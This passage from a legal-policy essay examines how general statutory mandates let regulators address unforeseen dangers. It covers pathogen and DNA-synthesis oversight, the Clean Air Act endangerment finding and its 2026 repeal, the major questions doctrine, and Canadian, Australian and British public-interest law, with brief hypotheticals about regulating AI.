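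The select agent list combines named risks with a general mandate, since officials can add any agent that poses a severe threat to public health. Unlike the 1976 guidelines, it binds private laboratories. Its weakness is that someone has to recognize an organism as dangerous before it is listed. In December 2022, a city code inspector in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed private laboratory with thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of serious diseases. The CDC found no select agents there, so it had little authority over the laboratory.

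For anything not on the list, the federal government still relies mainly on conditions attached to its funding. A 2024 policy on risky pathogen research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, applied to institutions that receive federal funds. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Grantees who violate the order's terms can lose federal funding for up to five years.

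DNA synthesis has the same gap. Companies make DNA to order and mail it to customers, and researchers have rebuilt whole viruses from DNA made this way. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The 2025 order required a revised version within 90 days. The White House missed both deadlines. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. But in an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

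No general federal law required a supplier to screen orders from customers without federal funding. The May 2025 executive order was more or less an admission of this gap, since it directed officials to prepare a strategy for controlling dangerous research that takes no federal money, and a legislative proposal wherever they lacked the authority. Fredrickson's committee had also reached the stage of seeking legislation in March 1977. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening.

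### Whether the gap did any harm

No one has traced a disease outbreak to the kind of recombinant organism that scientists at Asilomar feared. Many biologists conclude that Congress was right to leave the subject alone. NIH could loosen its guidelines as evidence came in, and by 1982 Americans could buy insulin from engineered *E. coli*. A licensing statute might have kept expensive precautions in place for years after scientists stopped thinking they were necessary. The five-year limit would have helped, but Congress often renews laws that are about to expire.

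Fifty years without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1 percent a year, which would be intolerable, there would still have been about a 60 percent chance of fifty years without one. The experiments on volunteers and mice are much better evidence, because they tested the feared mechanism directly. They support the narrower conclusion that weakened *E. coli* was a safe host for most foreign genes. They provide little reassurance about experiments that start with a virus already able to spread among people.

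Voluntary restraint also partly made up for the lack of legal controls. Singer reported complete compliance, as far as anyone could tell, with the pause and the Asilomar recommendations. Scientists destroyed materials that the stricter NIH guidelines later prohibited. The drug industry's trade association adopted the guidelines before any law required it, much as AI companies later made voluntary safety commitments. In 1977, however, a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a bacterial carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and had to start again. The field was small, most of its members needed federal grants, and nearly everyone knew what everyone else was doing, so it would be unwise to expect the same discipline from a worldwide market in synthetic DNA.

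Laboratories in those years were less safe than the recombinant DNA record suggests. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to one from around 1950 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, very likely because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer who worked upstairs. Neither outbreak involved gene splicing. Fredrickson had told the Senate that his committee wanted the new law to cover only recombinant DNA techniques. He had set up another committee to consider safety standards for NIH-supported research involving other biological hazards.

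## Greenhouse gases and the demand for clear authorization

Fredrickson's committee could not find a statute that clearly covered the possible harms of recombinant DNA. Congress had come close to writing such a statute for car exhaust. Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires the head of the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new motor vehicles that "in his judgment" causes or contributes to "air pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Lawyers call this judgment an endangerment finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the pollution must be dangerous and the vehicles must contribute to it. If the EPA finds both, it must regulate.

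The Clean Air Act defines its terms broadly. An air pollutant is any "air pollution agent", including any physical, chemical, biological or radioactive substance that enters the outside air. Effects on welfare include, but are not limited to, effects on soils, water, crops, wildlife, "weather, visibility, and climate". Congress put climate on that list in 1970 but did not mention global warming.

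### Lead in gasoline

*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the 1976 decision on leaded gasoline, arose from a 1973 EPA order requiring refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages. The dispute was over the meaning of "will endanger" in section 211 of the Clean Air Act, which covered fuel additives. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA had to prove that lead from car exhaust alone caused actual harm, although people also took in lead from food, water and old paint. A panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the EPA in 1975, but the full court reversed that ruling by five to four the next year.

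Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that endangering people means threatening them with harm, even if the harm never occurs. He thought danger depended on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm could qualify, as could a large chance of a lesser one. A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50 percent chance of 200 deaths both have an expected toll of 100 deaths. On this view, a 5 percent chance of an engineered epidemic would probably count as a danger, which the Benzene case left in doubt.

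Wright still required a significant risk and some factual basis for it, but he let the EPA draw conclusions from incomplete and conflicting data. He also refused to make the agency isolate the effect of car exhaust, which he compared to asking how much damage the fifteenth sleeping pill does in an overdose. Judge Wilkey, dissenting, thought past harm was the only convincing proof of future harm. Regulators could perhaps meet that standard for lead, which had been poisoning people for centuries, but they could never meet it in time to prevent a disaster that happens only once.

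Congress sided with Wright in 1977 by replacing the older wording in several parts of the Act with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". The House committee explained that it was endorsing *Ethyl*.

### Tobacco and carbon dioxide

In October 1999, nineteen organizations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. They cited a 1998 memorandum in which the agency's general counsel had concluded that carbon dioxide was a pollutant the agency had authority to regulate. Before the EPA replied, the Supreme Court decided a tobacco case that the next administration relied on to deny the petition.

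The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, and its statute defines a drug to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 the FDA decided that nicotine met this definition and restricted the sale and advertising of cigarettes to protect minors. The Supreme Court struck down the rules five to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Justice O'Connor accepted that tobacco was perhaps the greatest single threat to public health in the country. But she reasoned that the FDA could not allow a dangerous device with no medical benefit to stay on the market, so by its own reasoning it would have to ban cigarettes. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco statutes since 1965, on matters such as warning labels, all on the assumption that cigarettes would remain on sale. The FDA had also repeatedly told Congress that it had no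 jurisdiction over tobacco. O'Connor did not believe Congress would delegate so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion".

Justice Breyer argued in dissent that nicotine fit the statute's definition of a drug, that the statute existed to protect health, and that the FDA could choose a remedy short of a ban. In 2009 Congress explicitly gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco.

The EPA rejected the climate petition in 2003. Relying partly on *Brown & Williamson*, it concluded that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases to address climate change. It added that even if it had the power, it would not use it yet, because the science was uncertain, voluntary programs were under way, and rules for American cars might weaken the president's position in negotiations with developing countries.

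In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected both answers by five votes to four. Justice Stevens found that the definition of an air pollutant unambiguously covered carbon dioxide, a chemical substance that cars emit into the air. He conceded that the Congresses that wrote section 202 might not have realized that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. But he said they had understood that new science would soon make a rigid statute obsolete, and had chosen broad words to prevent that. Frankfurter had defended the FCC's mandate in much the same way in *NBC*.

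The clause in section 202 is a stronger basis for regulation than the "public interest" phrase on which the NAACP unsuccessfully relied, because the Clean Air Act's purpose is to protect health and welfare from air pollution, and the Act expressly includes climate in welfare. Someone who wants the EPA to act on warming therefore has less to prove.

Stevens distinguished the tobacco case on its facts. Regulating greenhouse gases would lead to emission standards, not a ban on cars, and the EPA had not spent decades denying its authority. The Transportation Department already set fuel-economy standards, but he thought the two agencies could carry out their overlapping duties without conflict.

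Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, argued that a substance had to be an "air pollution agent" before it could be an air pollutant, a step he thought Stevens had skipped. Otherwise, he wrote, "everything airborne, from Frisbees to flatulence" would qualify. The EPA had understood air pollution to mean impurities in the air near the ground, not a buildup of gases high in the atmosphere, and Scalia would have deferred to that reading under *Chevron*. He also saw nothing in the Act that required the administrator to make a judgment whenever someone asked for one.

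The EPA was slow to comply. In December 2007 its staff emailed a draft endangerment finding to the White House, where officials declined to open the message. The EPA issued the finding in December 2009, under a new president. It covered six gases and cited deaths from heat, worse ozone pollution, the spread of some diseases and more severe storms, as well as damage to crops, water supplies and coasts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA calculated that American motor vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's emissions of these gases in 2005 and about 23 percent of the country's.

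### Permits and power plants

When the EPA set its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, it believed that regulating a pollutant from cars automatically required large stationary sources of the same pollutant to get permits under two other programs. The Act put the threshold at 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the program and the type of source. That is a large amount of soot, but a large school or apartment building can emit more than that in carbon dioxide. The EPA estimated that the number of sources needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons a year.

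In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), Justice Scalia, now writing for the Court, rejected both the permit requirement and the adjusted threshold. He reasoned that the general definition of an air pollutant set an outer limit, but that the same words could have a narrower meaning in a program that would be unworkable if it covered carbon dioxide. In his view, an agency that has to change a number in its statute to make its interpretation workable has probably misread the statute. He also wrote that the Court expects Congress "to speak clearly" before giving an agency decisions of vast economic and political significance.

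But the Court also ruled, seven to two, that the EPA could require greenhouse gas controls at plants that already needed permits for ordinary pollutants. Although the EPA lost on its broader claim of authority, it could still regulate plants that produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with 86 percent under its full plan.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a Supreme Court majority opinion used the term "major questions doctrine" for the first time. Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA set limits for existing power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, the agency decided that the best system included shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. A coal plant could not meet the resulting limits just by running more efficiently, so its owner would have to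 run it less, build cleaner plants or buy credits from someone who had. The EPA expected coal's share of the country's electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, took two steps. He first asked whether the history and breadth of the claimed power, and its economic and political significance, gave the Court "reason to hesitate" before concluding that Congress had granted it. He found several:

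- The plan would restructure the national electricity market, at a cost of billions of dollars.
- The EPA had rarely used section 111(d), and had always based its limits on measures that made a plant run more cleanly.
- Deciding how much coal power the country should use required expertise in managing the grid, which the EPA did not traditionally have.
- Congress had considered and rejected similar programs, such as a national market in carbon permits.

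Roberts did not say how many of these are necessary or how much money is enough. Once the doctrine applies, the agency must show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the text. Roberts agreed that shifting to cleaner plants could be called a "system". But nearly anything could be, and he thought a word that vague could not give the agency so much authority.

The majority explained more fully why the authorization was not clear enough than what clear authorization would require. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, suggested looking at how directly the provision addresses the subject, how old it is, how the agency has read it before, and whether the task matches the agency's expertise. He was wary of agencies using an old statute about one problem to solve a new and different one. Any general mandate would have difficulty passing that test, because such mandates are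 meant to cover new problems.

A broadly worded law can still authorize a rule clearly enough when the agency is doing its usual job. In January 2022 the Court blocked an OSHA rule that required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests. The same day, it let the health department require vaccination at hospitals and nursing homes that take federal money, under a power to set conditions for patients' "health and safety". The health department had long required infection controls at those facilities, while OSHA had never imposed so broad a measure against a disease people could catch anywhere.

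Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia* with two colleagues, thought Congress had made "best system" broad on purpose. Legislators know they cannot foresee every problem, she argued, so they delegate in general terms to let an agency respond "to new and big problems". She read *Brown & Williamson* and the eviction case as ordinary interpretation. In each, an agency had strayed far from its usual work or had adopted a reading that clashed with the rest of the law. Controlling pollution from power plants, however, was the EPA's usual work. She also noted that the industry had met the plan's national targets years early without the plan, through the same shift away from coal. That weakens the claim that the plan would have transformed the economy, although the majority was more concerned with how much power the EPA claimed than with how aggressively the agency had used it.

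The justices who accept the major questions doctrine disagree about its basis. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's constitutional power to make laws. Justice Barrett, in a 2023 concurrence, called it common sense about context. In her example, a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun has not authorized a two-day trip to an out-of-town amusement park. Barrett's version gives agencies more room under vague mandates, because they can still use ordinary means against an unexpected danger. The Court divided over the doctrine again in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs.

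### Hazard, remedy and refusal

Lawyers often cite these cases for more than the Court decided, because it is easy to confuse whether a statute covers a hazard with whether it authorizes a particular remedy. On coverage, the Court held that tobacco fell outside the FDA's statute but that greenhouse gases fell within section 202. *West Virginia* concerned the remedy. The Court held only that the EPA could not set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants by assuming a national shift away from coal, and it did not put those emissions beyond the agency's reach. An agency can therefore have clear authority over a hazard and still lose because the statute does not authorize the remedy it chose.

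The remaining dispute is whether an agency with power over a hazard may decline to regulate it. In *Massachusetts*, Stevens allowed the EPA to refuse only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation, based on the statute, for not deciding. Uncertainty could justify refusal only if it was too profound for a reasoned judgment. Foreign policy and a preference for voluntary programs could not, because neither concerned whether the gases endangered anyone. The Court had deferred much more to the FCC over radio formats in *WNCN*, mostly because the statutes differ. Section 202 specifies what the EPA "shall" do once it makes a judgment about danger, whereas the public-interest standard left the FCC to decide what to do about formats.

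An agency that would rather not act has a strong reason to argue that it lacks authority, because the scientific evidence then does not matter. If it has authority and declines to use it, it must defend its reasons against that evidence.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The Trump administration took that route. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February, withdrew the 2009 finding and all greenhouse gas standards for cars, trucks and their engines. The agency had also proposed to argue that the science was too weak, but it dropped that argument from the final rule. It concluded that section 202 of the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to settle the science, so it made no new finding about danger. The 2016 finding on aircraft remained, and the rules for power plants and for oil and gas facilities were based on another part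 of the Act.

The EPA's main argument was that "air pollution" in section 202 means pollution that harms people or their surroundings through "local or regional exposure". Carbon monoxide poisons the person who breathes it. Nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form smog, and sulfur dioxide falls as acid rain. Carbon dioxide from a car harms people only indirectly, by mixing into the atmosphere worldwide, warming the planet and altering the weather. The EPA noted that it had conceded in its 2009 finding that none of the health effects came from direct exposure to greenhouse gases.

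The EPA supported its reading with dictionaries from around 1970, which defined pollution as contamination, and with the pollutants listed in section 202, all of which fit that reading. When Congress wanted to deal with the ozone layer in 1990, it added a separate part to the Act. The EPA argued that in 1970 the word "climate" in the definition of welfare meant the prevailing weather of a particular region. It also read "reasonably be anticipated" as a limit on how remote a harm could be, like the rule in injury cases that a defendant is liable only for foreseeable harm.

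That last argument is hard to reconcile with the history, because Congress added those words to endorse *Ethyl*, in which the court had refused to require step-by-step proof of cause and effect. The argument about climate is ingenious but has a gap. Gases emitted elsewhere can change a region's climate, so the old dictionary definition limits where the effect occurs but not where its cause lies. A change in climate also doesn't harm people through inhalation, so a strict exposure test would give the word "climate" very little effect. The idea of global warming was also known in 1970. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality discussed it that August in its first annual report.

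The EPA also warned that without its limit, section 202 would be unbounded and might unconstitutionally delegate legislative power, citing water vapor, a greenhouse gas that every car emits. But the requirement of danger already excludes water vapor, because exhaust vapor falls as rain within days and adds almost nothing to warming. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a delegation challenge to an equally general clause in the same Act, which tells the EPA to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health".

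The agency then invoked the major questions doctrine. It argued that in its 2009 finding it had claimed a new power under an old statute, that Congress had declined to pass climate legislation at about the same time, and that the standards had increasingly pushed manufacturers toward electric cars. The objection about electric cars has some force after *West Virginia*, but it applies to the standards and would at most justify withdrawing the strictest ones, such as those of 2024. Some industry commenters asked for little more than that. The EPA extended the objection to the finding itself, arguing that the finding made regulation compulsory.

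The EPA's last argument was that regulation would be futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gases from all new and existing American vehicles would lower global temperature by about 0.037°C in 2100 and sea level by 1.4 centimeters. It called these effects too small to count, and noted that measured temperatures had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. The comparison is misleading, because yearly variations mostly cancel out while the extra warming stays. The bigger problem with the argument is that if a hundred sources each cause 1 percent of the harm, a regulator that must ignore any source that small can't reduce the harm at all. Wright had answered this kind of reasoning with his example of the sleeping pills, and in *Massachusetts* Stevens observed, when deciding that the state could sue, that agencies do not usually solve massive problems "in one fell regulatory swoop".

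### The challenge in court

Opponents told the EPA during the comment period that *Massachusetts* had already settled the question. They noted that the definition of welfare includes "climate", and that Congress had not overridden the Court's decision in nearly twenty years while passing laws that treated greenhouse gases as pollutants. They also argued that, if the major questions doctrine was relevant, abandoning the whole program was as major a step as starting it.

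The EPA replied that in 2007 the Court had interpreted only "air pollutant", not "air pollution", and had expressly left open whether the agency must make an endangerment finding. Both statements are accurate, but it is doubtful that the Act therefore excludes harm from climate change. Stevens also wrote that the agency had "statutory authority" to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court sent the case back for the agency to judge whether the gases endangered health or welfare by changing the climate, which would have been pointless if the Act excluded such harm.

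The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) is a particularly damaging critique because its author once drafted a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute arguing for the EPA's reading. He still sympathizes with that reading but thinks *Massachusetts* rules it out. He thinks *Loper Bright* does not help the EPA, because Chief Justice Roberts was careful in that case to leave in place earlier rulings on what statutes mean.

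Seventeen health and environmental groups sued in the D.C. Circuit on the day the rule was published. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* records that 24 states and some cities and counties followed in March. In April, sixteen groups asked the EPA to reconsider, disputing its claim of futility. Parties also moved that month to delay the main briefs in court. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

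Two days later the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but declined to schedule the main arguments, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). Menton supports the repeal and suspects the judges of waiting for a new president. One of the motions asked the court to suspend the repeal. Watts Up With That?, which also opposes the finding, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that by mid-August the court still had not ruled on the motions or set a briefing schedule. Without a schedule by then, a decision on the merits before 2027 was very unlikely.

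The D.C. Circuit must follow *Massachusetts*, but the Supreme Court can narrow or overrule it. Nilsen (2026) noted in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* that all five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain and three more conservatives have joined them.

### What a ruling would mean for other statutes

The effect on other health-and-welfare clauses would depend on the Supreme Court's reasoning as much as on who won. Suppose a statute from 1990 lets a regulator set standards for factory control software that may endanger public safety, and its sponsors discussed only burst boilers. The regulator now fears software that could copy itself onto outside networks and disable hospitals. Under the approach in *Massachusetts*, the statute covers this danger because the product is factory control software and the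 harm is to public safety. If the Court accepted the EPA's account of "air pollution", the manufacturer would argue that the clause covers only accidents in and around the factory, since that is how everyone understood the problem in 1990.

A victory for the EPA on major questions grounds would go further. Until now the Court has mostly used the doctrine against sweeping remedies. If it applied the doctrine to an endangerment finding, a regulator might need explicit authority even to find that an unforeseen problem is dangerous, and larger dangers would require more explicit authority. Catastrophic risks would then be the hardest to regulate under general statutory language. A ruling based on futility would mainly hurt regulators of shared problems, in which no single source makes much difference.

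If the challengers won, general clauses would keep the breadth they had after *Massachusetts*, but the remedies would still have to satisfy *West Virginia*. The factory regulator could probably require tests and an emergency shutoff, but probably not order manufacturers to give up automated control. A victory based only on precedent would help other regulators less, because it would preserve one old interpretation without endorsing the method behind it.

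A recent D.C. Circuit decision suggests that regulators can still use general danger clauses against conventional hazards. The Superfund law on contaminated sites lets the EPA list substances that "may present substantial danger to the public health or welfare or the environment". In August 2026 three judges, two of them Trump appointees, unanimously upheld the listing of two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. They rejected the industry's demand for "fixed boundaries" on the clause, and the industry did not appeal, according to the National Law Review's *EPA's PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*. But the Superfund law is meant for toxic chemicals in soil and water, so the case did not test whether such a clause covers a new kind of harm.

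If the Supreme Court held that section 202 does not cover climate change, only Congress could restore the EPA's power, whereas a later administration could reverse a repeal based on science or discretion. The possible loss of that power worries some of the industries the repeal was meant to help. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Court threw out a suit by several states seeking court-ordered limits on power companies' carbon emissions, because Congress had given that job to the EPA. Nilsen reported that the American Petroleum Institute and other major industry groups did not campaign to end the federal finding. Experts told her that a patchwork of state laws and many nuisance suits might replace it.

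## The same question in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

Courts in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom have no major questions doctrine, but like the U.S. Supreme Court in *NAACP v. FPC*, they read "the public interest" in light of the surrounding statute, not as permission to do anything useful. They differ over how closely a regulator must keep to the statute's purposes. In merger law, the British Parliament has also tried listing the public interests that ministers may protect and letting ministers add to the list.

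### Canada

ATCO Gas, a utility in Alberta, wanted to sell land and buildings in Calgary that it no longer used. It needed approval from the Alberta Energy and Utilities Board, which allowed the sale after finding that it would not harm customers. The board then assigned two-thirds of the profit to customers and the rest to the company. It relied on section 15(3) of its statute, which let it impose any further conditions it considered "necessary in the public interest".

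In *ATCO Gas and Pipelines Ltd. v. Alberta (Energy and Utilities Board)* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held by four to three that the board had no power over the profit. Justice Bastarache agreed that the public interest was a "very wide and elastic" concept, but he thought it would be absurd to let the board attach any condition it liked to any order. He read the board's three statutes together and concluded that its main work was to set fair rates and keep the gas supply dependable. Customers paid for a service and did not acquire a share of the company's land. He could not imply the power without evidence that the board needed it in practice to achieve the statutes' objects. He gave the board's view no deference because the extent of its powers was a legal question outside its expertise.

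Bastarache added that the decision would have been unreasonable even if the board had had the power to make it. The board had found that the sale would not harm customers, so it had not identified any public interest that needed protection.

Justice Binnie, dissenting, thought Alberta had given its board broader powers than most regulators had, including general supervision of gas utilities and their owners. He considered the public interest largely a matter of opinion, and the board had explained its opinion. A utility that kept the whole profit from a sale might speculate in land or sell whatever had risen most in value, regardless of what was best for the gas business. If customers got the whole profit, the utility would have less reason to become more efficient. Regulators in comparable places had often divided such gains.

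Binnie had a good argument that the condition served the statute's purpose, because a utility that sells property for the wrong reasons may provide worse or more expensive service. The majority seems to have been moved mainly by the company's property rights. Bastarache would not read general words as letting the board take an owner's profit, and he noted that the legislature could grant that power expressly. His position resembles the American demand for clear authorization, but he based it on the right at stake, regardless of the size of the economic effect. A regulator that used a general clause to make a company destroy a trained AI model would probably meet the same objection.

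Alice Woolley, in *"Practical Necessity" or "Highly Sophisticated Opportunism"?*, described the board's power as limited by the mandate the Court itself had identified for it. The board had little say in defining that mandate.

The next dispute was over cable and satellite companies in Canada that carried local television stations' signals without paying for them. In 2010 the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) proposed to let private stations negotiate a fee, and to forbid carriage of their signals if the talks failed. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada rejects the CRTC's proposed TV Tax regime*, the CRTC asked the Federal Court of Appeal whether it had the power to do this, and a divided panel said yes.

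The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that answer by five votes to four in *Reference re Broadcasting Regulatory Policy CRTC 2010-167 and Broadcasting Order CRTC 2010-168* (2012), usually called the Broadcasting Reference. The Broadcasting Act let the CRTC make regulations on matters it thought necessary to further its objects, and gave it a long list of policies to pursue, such as strengthening the country's cultural, political, social and economic fabric. Justice Rothstein held that these policies guide how the CRTC uses powers granted elsewhere in the Act but do not create new ones. He wrote that if a link to some policy were enough, the CRTC would have something "akin to unfettered discretion" (reproduced in The Litigator, 2012). Two years earlier, in *Comcast*, Judge Tatel had rejected the FCC's use of policy statements for much the same reason.

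The majority also found that the CRTC's plan conflicted with the Copyright Act, which already set out when cable companies could retransmit a station's signal. According to Lexpert's summary of the ruling, the plan would have created a new type of copyright.

Justices Abella and Cromwell, writing for the dissenters, argued that Parliament had given the CRTC general powers so that it could carry out broadcasting policy as conditions changed. They added that courts had long upheld CRTC measures linked to one of the listed policies. Fees would help pay for the local programs that Parliament wanted stations to make. The dissenters saw no conflict with copyright because the stations would be bargaining under a broadcasting rule. Their test would work well for a statute with a few specific aims, but the Broadcasting Act's aims were so numerous and broad that almost any rule for broadcasters could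 pass.

Seven years later the Court rewrote the rules on deference in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. The Citizenship Act withholds citizenship by birth from the children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government", and an official decided that this phrase covered his parents. The Court restored his citizenship because the official had not dealt with strong evidence that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

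*Vavilov* established a presumption that courts will ask only whether an official's decision was reasonable, even when the official was interpreting the limits of their own powers. The Court abolished the category of "jurisdictional" questions, on which judges had owed officials no deference. It gave "in the public interest" as an example of language that leaves a decision-maker more flexibility. But a reasonable reading must still fit the statute's text, context and purpose, and the official in Vavilov's case lost under this standard.

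The presumption does not apply where a statute provides an appeal to the courts, and judges then decide questions of law for themselves. Parties can appeal the legal rulings of both the CRTC and Alberta's utility regulator, so in a case like *ATCO* the courts would still not defer to the board on the scope of its powers. The Court applied this exception on the same day in *Bell Canada v. Canada* (2019). The CRTC wanted Canadians to see the American advertisements during the Super Bowl, and relied on a power to make cable companies carry particular channels on whatever terms it thought appropriate. By seven votes to two, the Court held that under that power the CRTC could only order companies to carry a channel and attach terms to that order.

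A Canadian regulator's freedom to read a new danger into a general phrase may therefore depend on an appeal clause unrelated to that danger. Without such a clause, the regulator is in a better position than an American agency after *Loper Bright*.

### Australia

The High Court of Australia reads the phrase more broadly. In *O'Sullivan v. Farrer* (1989), a New South Wales liquor licensing case, it held that "in the public interest" calls for a discretionary value judgment about facts the statute leaves undefined. The decision-maker may consider any reason unless the statute's subject matter, scope and purpose show it to be "definitely extraneous" to the statute's objects.

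That test came from *Browning* (1947), which shows how much it allows. An irrigation commission had refused to let a farmer transfer his lease to an Italian buyer because it thought Italians were usually poor irrigation farmers and too many were settling in the area. Justice Dixon did not think those reasons clearly fell outside the irrigation statute, and the refusal stood. His test requires the objector to show that a consideration is unconnected to the statute's purposes, whereas *NAACP* requires anyone who wants a regulator to consider a harm to connect it to those purposes.

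*Pilbara Infrastructure v. Australian Competition Tribunal* (2012) applied the test to a much larger dispute. Fortescue, an iron ore company, wanted to use railways that BHP and Rio Tinto had built to carry their own ore through Western Australia. A minister could open the lines to competitors if several conditions were met, one of which was that access "would not be contrary to the public interest". The High Court said the range of matters he could consider was "very wide indeed" and included social and political considerations. The Court thought this was why Parliament had given the decision to a minister, and that a tribunal should be slow to replace his view of the public interest with its own. It sent the case back because the tribunal had held a new inquiry when it should have reconsidered the minister's decision on much the same material.

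Suppose an Australian minister had to decide whether a large data center was in the public interest. The minister would have a better chance than an American power regulator of lawfully weighing the danger of the AI models trained there, although a judge might still find that danger extraneous to a statute about electricity supply. A public-interest test widens the reasons a minister can consider, but it doesn't let the minister make new kinds of decision. The minister in *Pilbara* could open a railway to competitors or leave it closed, but the public-interest condition gave him no power to write safety rules for trains. Australian judges decide for themselves how far a power extends, and in *City of Enfield* (2000) the High Court declined to adopt *Chevron*.

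### Padfield and the merger list

The leading British case arose from a dispute over milk prices. The Milk Marketing Board bought milk from farmers in England and Wales at prices that varied by region. Farmers in the south-east, close to the London market, thought their premium was too low, but farmers from other regions outnumbered them on the board. A statute provided for a committee to investigate complaints "if the Minister in any case so directs", and the minister refused to refer the south-eastern farmers' complaint.

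In *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords ruled against the minister by four to one. Lord Reid held that Parliament must have meant ministers to use the discretion to promote the "policy and objects" of the Act, and that courts decide what those are. The minister had worried that if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect him to act on it. Reid thought this was a bad reason to refuse an investigation. The committee then upheld the complaint, but the minister declined to change the prices, so the winning side got little beyond a proper inquiry, as with FERC's estimate of pipeline emissions.

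Courts also apply *Padfield* to ministers who go beyond a statute's purpose. In a 2020 case brought by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that a minister could not use his power to issue guidance on how local government pension funds invest to stop them from pursuing boycotts contrary to British foreign policy. The judges were enforcing the purpose of a pensions statute and did not need to decide whether the foreign policy was sound.

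For mergers, Parliament replaced a general public-interest test with a list. The Enterprise Act 2002 left most mergers to the competition authorities and let a minister intervene only on grounds specified in section 58. National security was the original ground, and in 2003 Parliament added several concerning newspapers and broadcasting. A minister can add another by order if both Houses approve. In an emergency, the minister can intervene first, on a ground he or she thinks should be listed, and get approval afterwards. If approval does not come within 24 weeks, the minister can no longer rely on the new ground.

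Ministers used this procedure during the banking crisis of 2008. On 18 September, three days after Lehman Brothers failed, Lloyds TSB announced that it would buy HBOS, a large British mortgage lender that was running out of funding. The business secretary intervened the same day to protect the stability of the UK financial system, a ground that was not yet on the list. The order adding it took effect on 24 October. The Office of Fair Trading warned that the merger might substantially reduce competition in personal current accounts, mortgages and Scottish small-business banking. Such a warning would normally have led to a full investigation, but on 31 October a new business secretary, Lord Mandelson, decided that financial stability mattered more and let the merger go ahead.

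In June 2020 UK ministers added a new public-interest ground for intervening in takeovers: the country's ability to combat public health emergencies and mitigate their effects. They feared that foreign buyers would acquire British medical suppliers cheaply during the pandemic. The order adding the ground took effect within days of the announcement.

The procedure is a good answer to the complaint that legislators cannot list risks they have not foreseen. Ministers named a new ground in about five weeks in 2008 and much faster in 2020, and both Houses voted on it, so nobody had to argue that "national security" included financial stability. The Lloyds merger also shows that a minister can use a new ground to set aside a protection, since the new ground let through a deal that competition law might have stopped.

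The orders could be short because the Act already supplied the investigators, the deadlines and the power to block a sale. Ministers could use the same procedure to add loss of control over AI to section 58, and then stop the sale of an AI laboratory to a buyer with a poor safety record. That would not help if the laboratory built a dangerous model without being sold. The separate national security regime that took over from section 58 in 2022, which requires buyers to notify the government of many acquisitions of AI companies, has the same limitation.

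### Britain's existing regulators and AI

For AI, the UK's Conservative government chose general principles without new powers. Its March 2023 white paper asked regulators to apply five principles within their existing remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Regulators had no legal duty to follow them. Lord Harper, a former transport secretary in that government, still defended the approach in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). He wanted existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation, and he opposed a single AI regulator.

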